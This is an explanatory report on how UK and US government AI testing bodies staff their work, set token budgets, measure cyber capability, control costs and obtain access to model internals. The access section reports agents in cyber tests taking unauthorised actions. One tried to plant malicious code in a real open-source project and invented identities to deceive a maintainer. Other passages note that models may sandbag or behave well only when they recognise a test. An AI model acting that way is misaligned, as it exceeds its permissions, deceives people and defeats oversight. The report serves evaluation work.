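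Conflict-of-interest rules make the pay gap worse for the people with the most relevant experience. Salvador and colleagues note that recruits from industry usually have to divest most of their shares in private technology companies. An engineer with five years at a developer may hold shares worth far more than a government salary, and would have to sell them, perhaps at a bad time, and give up future grants. The rule has a good purpose, but it doesn't affect new graduates with no shares, so it tends to push recruitment towards people who have never worked at a developer.

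### Why people join, and for how long

In its job advertisements, UK AISI mainly promises things that developers cannot easily offer: access to unreleased models from several companies, plenty of computing, direct influence on government, and freedom to do research without pressure to ship a product. Access to several companies' models is probably the most distinctive, since a developer's employees can rarely examine a rival's unreleased system. The institute also lets staff publish and collaborate with outsiders, which protects their standing in the field if they later leave.

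These attractions seem to work. According to the red-team advertisement, the institute's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. With more than 100 technical staff, the institute has evidently found many people who will accept the pay. It has not shown that it can fill its most specialised posts, or how long such people stay.

CAISI can offer much of the same work, but its staff have had less opportunity to publish since the administration stopped it from releasing model assessments in June 2026. People have also left the centre, and it has no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November. A researcher who would take a large pay cut for interesting public work may hesitate if that work might not be published and the next director could change it.

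Short tours are one way to limit the financial sacrifice. Two years at CAISI would cost the engineer in the main example about $660,000 before tax, but that may be bearable for someone who intends to return to industry. The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, recruits cohorts of 1,000 fellows for technical roles lasting one to two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Salvador and colleagues. That suggests many technologists would consider public service, though expressing interest is not a commitment and few of these people will be specialists in testing frontier models.

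Agencies can also borrow staff temporarily under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost with those employers. For Tech Force fellows, agencies pay the full salaries. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to provide $50 million so that OPM can pay a third of those salaries.

High turnover is the drawback of short tours. A centre with 30 technical staff on two-year tours has to hire 15 people a year to stay the same size, and with one-year tours it has to hire 30. If a newcomer needs four months to learn the tests and get the necessary permissions, that takes up a sixth of a two-year tour and a third of a one-year tour. Training newcomers also takes experienced colleagues away from testing. Tours of at least two years, built around a permanent core that maintains the tests, would avoid the worst of these losses,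 but the permanent staff would face the pay gap for much longer.

### Specialists and single points of failure

A team's total headcount does not show which tests it can do. UK AISI recruits separately for its cyber, chemical and biological, and red-team work, as *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* and two of its other job advertisements show. The cyber team builds ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a multi-step attack without harming real systems. An engineer on that team has to know how attackers move through a network, how to make a simulated network realistic, and how to tell whether a model succeeded or found a shortcut. A biosecurity specialist has to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and a few weeks of training would not prepare either of them to do the other's job.

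General machine-learning engineers are easier to move between teams because they can connect a model to its tools, run the tests and fix broken code. But they usually cannot write a good biology marking scheme or judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, so hiring more of them may not improve a government tester's understanding of a model's biological risk.

NIST's list of 34 posts shows that even a large expansion could leave few specialists in some fields. The list includes five AI evaluation scientists and two "members of technical staff", a title common at AI developers. Only two posts are for specialists in cyber offence. None has biology or chemistry in its title, although the money is partly meant for work on chemical and biological threats. A biologist could fill one of the general research posts, and CAISI can ask other agencies for help, but their specialists may not be free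 in the week a model arrives.

Having a second specialist in each subject makes a tester much less likely to lose all its expertise in a subject when staff leave. If a tester covers six subjects with one specialist each, and each specialist has a 25% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one subject loses its only specialist is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. With two specialists per subject, the chance that both leave a particular subject is 0.25², or about 6%, and the chance of losing at least one of the six subjects falls to about 32%.

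The 25% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that people leave independently and that nobody replaces them within the year. Departures often come in clusters, because a pay freeze or a change of leadership affects everyone at once. A second specialist would then offer less protection than calculated. Still, a small tester might do better to hire a second specialist in each of its two or three most important subjects than to add a new subject.

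Losing a specialist may also effectively end a line of testing without an announcement. The automated tasks still run, but nobody is left who can update them when models improve or notice that a surprising score is wrong. Outside contractors can fill some gaps if someone in government knows enough to check their work.

The loss of a few senior people could have a similar effect at CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the centre. If CAISI has about 30 people, that is a tenth of its staff. The report did not name the three, and they might keep supervising tests from their new offices. But if any of them is the only senior person in a subject, the move could matter more than losing several junior engineers.

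### Movement between developers and state testers

Recruits from AI developers bring knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere. Someone who has trained frontier models knows which prompts and settings tend to bring out their abilities, where safeguards usually fail, and what a developer could reasonably provide if asked. That knowledge saves time during elicitation, when testers have the least time to spare. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, according to Transformer. UK AISI's early recruits included senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

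Recruits from AI companies may go easy on their former employers because they have friends there or share the company's assumptions about which risks are serious. Selling their shares removes one motive, but an engineer who hopes to return to a developer in 18 months still has some reason not to embarrass it, even if they never consciously think about it. Fixed-term tours strengthen this incentive because everyone on a tour will soon need another employer.

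Part-time service would create a more direct conflict of interest. Salvador and colleagues suggest a "Tech Force Reserve", whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. They propose piloting it at the Pentagon. If CAISI used reservists employed by AI developers, some might see a competitor's unreleased model and then go back to work on their own company's next one. Developers that share models voluntarily would have good reason to object.

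UK AISI employs people who used to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has found vulnerabilities in both companies' models. This is some evidence that former employees of developers can be demanding testers, but it does not rule out subtler favouritism. A biased tester would be more likely to leave a difficult question out of the test plan than to hide a vulnerability that colleagues had seen.

Suspected loyalty to a former employer can hurt recruitment even when there is no sign of bias. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as head of CAISI. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Other Anthropic researchers may now wonder whether giving up their shares for a government job is worth the risk.

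The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is recusal, under which staff do not work on a former employer's models. This is easier for a large team such as UK AISI, which has over 100 technical staff and can more easily reassign people. On a small team, if two of five cyber specialists came from the same developer, recusal would leave three to test its models, and possibly nobody who could maintain the cyber range. A small tester could let recused staff build the general tests but keep them away from the scoring and the final report for that developer's models. Preregistration, which UK AISI already practises, also leaves less room for favouritism.

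A one- or two-year ban on returning to industry would address conflicts of interest over future jobs more directly, but it would make government posts much less attractive to the people state testers most need. Few senior engineers would accept the ban without full pay for that period, which neither government seems likely to offer. Recusal and public disclosure of previous employers would provide weaker protection, but a small tester could probably adopt both without losing most of its candidates.

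## Computing costs and how they change a test result

Even a well-staffed tester has to decide how much computing a model may use on each task, and that limit can determine whether the model passes. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from the summer of 2026, reports that when the institute raised the limit twentyfold in its cyber tests, the length of task that leading models could complete reliably rose from roughly two hours of a skilled person's time to 14.

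### Tokens, budgets and attempts

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually charge by the token. A token budget is the most tokens a model may process while attempting one task. In the UK AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count everything the model reads, its private reasoning and what it writes toward this budget. Agents use up the budget quickly because they normally reread the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, an agent processes about 5 million tokens over 100 steps. When the conversation passes 130,000 tokens, UK AISI's software replaces the older parts with a summary so that the model can continue.

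A tester can spend a budget on one long attempt, which researchers call serial use, or divide it among several shorter, independent attempts, which they call parallel use. A long attempt gives the model room to explore and fix its mistakes, while several short ones give it more chances to succeed. If each short attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so ten attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance overall. But if a task takes 30 million tokens and each attempt gets 3 million, p is zero and all ten attempts fail.

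McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones at the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the rate rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models change real software, splitting the budget helped only when the total approached 30 million tokens. Testers therefore can't count on many short attempts to replace a few long ones, especially with new models.

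Long attempts eventually lose some of their advantage over repeated attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared coding agents with expert human contestants in programming competitions. The humans' returns to extra effort grew as they worked. But after an agent had summarised its history a few times, giving it more tokens improved its results no faster than using those tokens for independent new attempts would have. A sensible plan might be to make each attempt long enough for the hardest tasks, then spend any remaining money on repeats.

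### Capability curves

A capability curve plots a model's measured performance against the amount of computing it was allowed to use. If the curve is still rising at the tester's computing limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports an early experiment run with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates kept rising as the budgets grew, and they rose more for the newer models. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as failures. AISI warns that its samples were large enough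 to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates.

Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The post's example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. At the same rate, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

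*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains this steady rise by looking at individual tasks. The number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies fairly little between successful attempts, so success on that task rises steeply over a narrow range of budgets. Across a suite with tasks of many sizes, these steep rises combine into a smooth curve. But METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, notes that returns to extra spending can also follow a power law or no consistent relationship.

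McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to seven benchmarks. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task five times with software telling it whether each answer was correct, and five times without that feedback. The study reused cyber results from an overlapping group of ten models. The table shows the average gain on the five non-cyber benchmarks when the limit rose from the top of the range that published tests typically use to the study's own limit.

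| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16M | 30M | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points |

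The software gains are small mostly because the usual limits are already generous. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. The mathematics gain is much less certain than it looks in the table, because it comes from only 12 tasks and differs widely between models.

HealthBench is the clearest exception, as all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Even so, ten separate attempts at a HealthBench question had a 78% chance of producing at least one good answer, against 50% for one long attempt, though this helps only a user who can recognise the good answer. Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether it was right and nine when it did not.

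Large computing budgets are therefore probably most useful to government testers in cybersecurity, where an attacker soon knows whether an exploit works. Someone following a model's advice in a biology laboratory might wait weeks to find out whether it worked. But none of the seven benchmarks measures help with biological or chemical weapons, so the study doesn't show how much computing testers need to measure it.

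McFadyen and colleagues' curves also cannot fall, because a task counts as solved from the first correct submission, even if the model later changes its answer. Some models do get worse with more thinking. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the accuracy of two small open-weight models on competition mathematics peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. Counting the best submission suits a test of what a skilled attacker could extract, but it overstates what an ordinary user would get.

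To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues measure the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase:

Rate at the limit = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

A rate below one point counts as a plateau. On the institute's 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts each, that allows roughly one extra success among 355 attempts. All ten models tested on those tasks were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show the most they could do.

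Readers of published scores often can't apply this check, because the token limit is missing. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Time horizons at different budgets

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. UK AISI uses a rate of 80% for its cyber tasks. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare them over time. It acknowledged that this limit understates what the models can do. Without it, leading models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate a horizon.

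The later estimate of 14 hours at 50 million tokens is uncertain. In May the longest task in the suite took a person 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless the institute has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond anything the models attempted in that suite. The horizon is still probably much longer than two hours. The evidence from another recent model is firmer. Its horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours with the same increase in budget, which is well within the range of the tasks.

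The token budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, the institute had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months. Ministers who saw only the 4.7-month estimate would expect to have more time to prepare than they do.

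Some of the apparent speed may come from measuring progress by how long tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. If cyber tasks behave similarly, a model could pass quickly from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement. Both of UK AISI's budget comparisons start above 30 minutes, so this problem affects them less than it affects the long-run trend.

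Studies also differ on whether newer models make better use of each extra token. AISI reports that newer models gain more from larger budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget has grown over time. McFadyen and colleagues found clear improvement on cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little on the other three benchmarks they analysed. AISI's and MIRI's findings both imply that a budget large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

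### The Last Ones

UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first scouting the network to taking it over and extracting protected data. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model must link steps across many machines, for example by stealing a password on one machine and using it to enter another. If the model doesn't finish, it receives a partial score based on the number of steps it completed.

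Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. According to AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap between the two checkpoints precisely, but the newer one was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which suggests that the improvement was real.

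No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester that applied the 2.5-million-token limit from the time-horizon work would have recorded no completions, even for a model that could finish the range more often than not. Repeating the test at that limit would not have corrected the mistake.

The institute itself had to limit how many long attempts it ran. For three older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, it ran 15 attempts of up to 10 million tokens and only five of up to 100 million. Its results are therefore least precise at the token budgets where completion becomes possible.

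The range is also easier to attack than a well-run company network, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but does not claim that it could defeat good defences. So the test may overstate the danger to well-defended networks, even when a small token budget makes the model look less skilled than it is.

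### Human task time and tokens

The Last Ones fits a broader pattern in which tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. UK AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Human time and this minimum token count follow a power law, meaning that one is proportional to the other raised to a fixed exponent. AISI puts the exponent at roughly 0.7 to 1.0 in a footnote that refers to a forthcoming paper, but doesn't say which quantity is raised to it.

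The exponent b could mean either that the number of tokens, N, is proportional to Tᵇ, where T is human time, or that T is proportional to Nᵇ. Under the first reading, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs at most 60 times as many tokens. Under the second, N is proportional to T^(1/b), where 1/b is 1.0 to about 1.4, so the same task needs 60 to 350 times as many.

The same footnote gives rough token counts of thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. The next table compares both readings with these counts, assuming that a one-minute task uses 5,000 tokens and a working week is 40 hours.

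| Human time | If N is proportional to Tᵇ | If T is proportional to Nᵇ | Rough count in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Up to 0.3M | 0.3M to 1.7M | Millions |
| 20 hours | Up to 6M | 6M to 125M | – |
| 40 hours | Up to 12M | 12M to 340M | Billions |

Only the second reading gives millions of tokens for an hour's work, and it comes much closer than the first to billions for a week's. It also allows for the 30 million tokens that The Last Ones required, whereas the first reading allows no more than 6 million. Human time therefore almost certainly rises with tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0, which means that token needs grow at least as fast as task length.

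On this reading, the tokens a tester needs could soon cost more than a fixed budget allows, and UK AISI's planned funding stays flat until 2030. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow almost sixfold in a year, and the tokens needed for a task at the horizon grow between sixfold and about 13-fold. Falling token prices would offset part of the added cost, and models may come to need fewer tokens for the same task.

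The power law may also understate how many tokens long tasks need. The data include only tasks that some agent solved, so they omit any long task that needs more tokens than testers allowed. The human times are also uncertain, because the institute timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### The cost of a test campaign

The computing cost of a campaign is the product of four numbers:

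Cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

In UK AISI's March experiment, which limited each attempt to 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. An attempt that used all 50 million tokens for $60 would cost $1.20 per million. This price is probably low largely because agents reread so much text, and developers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of about $80 for an attempt at The Last Ones, or $0.80 per million tokens if it uses all 100 million.

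The next table shows the cost of five campaigns at $1.20 per million tokens and at $6, an assumed price for a more expensive model. It assumes every attempt uses its whole token budget. The last campaign is hypothetical, but its budget has a precedent. A model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

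| Campaign on one model | Attempts | Total tokens | Cost at $1.20 per million | Cost at $6 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 10 attempts of 100M tokens | 10 | 1 billion | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| 71 cyber tasks, 5 attempts of 2.5M each | 355 | 0.9 billion | $1,065 | $5,325 |
| 71 cyber tasks, 5 attempts of 50M each | 355 | 17.8 billion | $21,300 | $106,500 |
| 107 agent tasks, 5 attempts of 50M each | 535 | 26.8 billion | $32,100 | $160,500 |
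| 20 week-long tasks, 5 attempts of 1 billion each | 100 | 100 billion | $120,000 | $600,000 |

Actual costs would usually be lower because many attempts finish early. At the institute's average of $10, the 107-task campaign would cost $5,350. Testing both the customer version and the helpful-only version with three sets of prompts each would multiply any of these costs by six. Grading with a second model and running the simulated networks would add more.

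These sums are small for UK AISI but could be hard for CAISI to afford. In the Institute for Progress's model, staff and overheads would take about $8.5 million of CAISI's $10 million budget, and computing would get about $680,000 a year, equal to 8% of the staff and overhead figure. That would buy about 21 of the 107-task campaigns at the lower price or four at the higher price, but only one campaign of week-long tasks at the higher price. Until now, a shortage of staff or access has probably limited CAISI's cyber testing more than the price of tokens has, but that could change as tasks grow longer.

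An attacker's bill is much smaller, because one success may be enough. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts at The Last Ones cost $80 each and three succeed, each success costs about $267. As the budget grows, cost per success usually falls at first, because the model starts to succeed, and later rises, because more money goes to attempts that will fail anyway. A tester can avoid waste by choosing the budget at which cost per success is lowest. But a well-funded attacker may spend more than that, so a test of the worst case should too.

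UK AISI's posts on these experiments report what the runs cost but not who pays. The institute might pay list prices, get a discount or be given free access by the developers. Free tokens would make the table's costs much less of a constraint, but the developer could then limit how many the tester gets. Even a tester that pays in full needs the developer to supply enough capacity. Finishing 26.8 billion tokens in a week means processing about 44,000 a second.

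Publicly owned supercomputers would help little with testing closed models, because developers keep the weights on their own servers or those of their cloud partners. The supercomputers could run open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, or the simulated networks in which agents work. UK AISI stored its test environment files for two software benchmarks on Amazon's cloud, so it uses commercial computing for at least part of this work.

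### Stopping early and forecasting from cheap runs

UK AISI has released optstop, a free program that ends a test once further attempts would add little information. Many tests give every question the same number of attempts, even when the first few have settled the result. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes how the program instead recalculates, as results arrive, the range in which the true score probably lies. If θ_L and θ_U are the ends of that range, it stops when

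θ_U − θ_L < δ

By default, the range has a 97% probability of containing the true score and δ is 0.05, so the estimate is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The program applies this rule to single questions and to groups of questions. It can also stop if the range is no longer narrowing.

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings on public benchmarks, with three kinds of scoring and low, middling and high scores. Each setting had about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. He ran all the attempts and checked when optstop would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a 57% saving, a tester could give each remaining attempt 2.3 times as many tokens for the same money.

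These tests used short questions and writing tasks, which cost much less to run than long agent tasks. An agent suite with five attempts per task has fewer repeats to cut, and UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that designs with fewer repeats may save less. Cutting a few attempts still helps when each one is expensive.

When successes are rare, a long series of failures can make a low score look precise before the first success. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the range as five times as wide as it is, so it samples for longer. The nine main tests never triggered this safeguard because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch examines it separately in an appendix.

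A simplified calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the tester starts with no view about that chance. Under these assumptions, the ordinary rule would stop after about 68 straight failures, and the stricter safeguard after about 350. UK AISI's 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts each, make 355 attempts. For a model that fails them all, optstop with the safeguard would save only about five attempts.

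The optstop program also cannot detect when the token limit is too low. If every attempt at The Last Ones stops at 2.5 million tokens, it will efficiently and correctly find that the completion rate is very close to zero at that limit, even if the model succeeds six times in ten with 100 million.

Forecasts from shorter runs address the token limit more directly. Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, and could tell successive generations of AI models apart. Even if they did 20 runs for each of their 107 tasks, the short runs would use at most 2.1 billion tokens, about 8% of the 26.8 billion in the full test. A tester could use such a forecast to choose which models to test in full.

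Ranking two models is easier than predicting which dangerous tasks the better one can do. Jorgensen and colleagues found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve from older models and limited data. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, so a forecast based on the average trend will be wrong about many individual tasks. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget grows. Finding that point for a new model still takes some full-length runs, and the tester should use them first on the dangerous tasks that no earlier model has solved.

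## Access to models and their internals

A larger token budget won't reveal an ability that a model's safeguards block. To find such abilities, testers need access to model internals, such as weights, activations, unfiltered reasoning and training information, which ordinary users cannot see or change. They may also need a version of the model that is not released to customers.

Researchers usually sort access into three levels. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), black-box access means that a tester can only send a model inputs and read what it writes. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the numbers inside the model, and white-box access adds a full view and the ability to train the model further. Black-box access is a broad category that includes both an ordinary customer account and a version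 of the model with no safeguards.

### From the public interface to the weights

A tester with a customer account can find out what the released product does for its users and how well its safeguards withstand attack, but can't be certain what the model could do without those safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests may leave testers with too few runs for statistically significant results.

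Testers can measure a model's capability much more directly when its safeguards are reduced or removed. The developer can supply a helpful-only model, switch off the classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), or do both. Testers can also work out how much each safeguard contributes. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks with all safeguards off, 50 with its trained refusals restored, and two with the classifiers running as well. The refusals stop 10 tasks and the classifiers stop another 48, so a way around the classifiers would be serious.

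Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of it. The full text helps testers tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, refused, or deliberately underperformed. It may also contain dangerous plans that never appear in the answer. But the text is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, so reasoning that shows no sign of underperformance is only weak evidence that the model was trying its best.

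Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. It helps testers see what the model could do for someone able to retrain it, such as a thief who had stolen the weights. Testers who cannot fine-tune have to guess at this. Fine-tuning also checks elicitation, which is how well the tester's prompts bring out the model's abilities. If a few hundred worked examples turn failures into passes, the earlier score reflected the tester's prompts more than the model's abilities.

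Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 runs, a tester who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. With log-probabilities, a single run can show how likely that answer is. Log-probabilities help less with long answers, because a model can word them in many ways.

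Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to detect patterns in them, such as one that appears when the model recognises a test. They can then alter that pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. This helps them investigate whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, which they can rarely determine from outputs alone. Probes make mistakes, though, and no known method can produce a complete list of a model's abilities from its internals.

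A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A tester with a copy of them could keep the same version of the model for years, repeat old tests on it, and run secret tasks without the developer seeing them. Most analysis of internals doesn't require a copy, because the developer can run the analysis on its own servers and return the results. Charnock and colleagues call such controlled arrangements structured access.

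### Information about training and earlier tests

Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model as separate from access to the model itself. This information includes details of the training data, the developer's own test results, the safeguards and the settings used in the released product. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, instead counts training data and development documents as part of white-box access. Keeping the two separate is more practical because a tester can have one without the other. A developer can send a safeguards report to a tester who has only a customer account, and a tester who has the weights may not know what data the model was trained on.

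Information about a model's training can change how testers interpret its scores. A high score on a biology test is much weaker evidence of capability if the questions and answers were in the training data. The developer's own results show which risks it has examined and which prompts worked, which can save days of elicitation. They can also lead testers to overlook the same problems the developer did, so it is sensible to design the main tests before reading those results.

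Testers often can't verify what developers report about their models. For example, if a developer reports that fine-tuning did not improve a model's virology score, a tester needs fine-tuning access to repeat the experiment.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access that combine model access with information, and match them to the code's wording.

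| Level | Model access | Information | Wording in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

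The last column is hard to apply before testing, because the test is partly meant to measure how far the model has advanced. A developer that honestly expected a minor update could give testers too little access to discover its mistake.

### Developers' security objections

Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of outside testing: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, ways around its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate how severe each risk is for six types of access, from simple queries to the developer's computing infrastructure. The paper draws on 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, so its ratings are only a rough guide for government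 testers.

One objection, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that testers who can fine-tune a model and examine its classifiers learn how to defeat its protections, and that knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Another is that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A tester who works with several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is a natural worry about state testers because they examine competing companies' models.

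These reasons support controlling access more strongly than refusing it. Developers can issue temporary accounts, log what testers do, and show sensitive documents only in supervised rooms. Theft of the weights is probably the gravest risk, and structured access avoids sending out a copy. Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, has said the companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping testers out would not make the weights safe, although every extra copy would give thieves another target.

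Edwards reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. One candidate is the secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which two parties can combine a model and a test without revealing them to each other. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools need to become more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

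### Staff and facilities for deeper access

A model without safeguards can be a hazard during testing. In cyber tests that UK AISI reported in August 2026, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

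Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls had contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment. A tester that wants models without safeguards therefore needs engineers to isolate them and staff to monitor them while they run. If its containment fails, it may lose access to later models as well.

Fine-tuning requires people who can train models and specialists who can write the training examples, which may be dangerous material. Each fine-tuned version needs its own tests. Running UK AISI's 107 agent tasks on three fine-tuned versions as well as the original would raise the typical bill from about $5,350 to $21,400. Most testers could afford that, but reviewing the additional transcripts would take a lot of staff time.

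Studying activations requires researchers who know what to look for, partly because nobody can store them all. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, produces 2 megabytes of activations per token, or 2 terabytes for a million tokens. Holding the weights would be even more demanding, because the tester would need specialised hardware to run the model, and a building, network and vetted staff that the developer trusted to protect it.

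A centre of CAISI's size could not do all this for every model. It might learn more from a helpful-only version and the developer's test results than from weights it had no team to study. UK AISI is better placed to use deeper access, but the developer must also spare engineers to set it up. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a dedicated liaison for each evaluation and follow common standards, so that staff spend less time negotiating terms.

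### What developers have given state testers

The two governments have had early access to some important models. They jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with US CAISI and UK AISI. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) says that early consultations grew into a partnership in which both bodies received Anthropic's systems at various stages of development. Ticong adds that they received non-public configurations, internal security information, early versions of safeguards, and data from the classifiers. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's agreements with the two bodies as voluntary.

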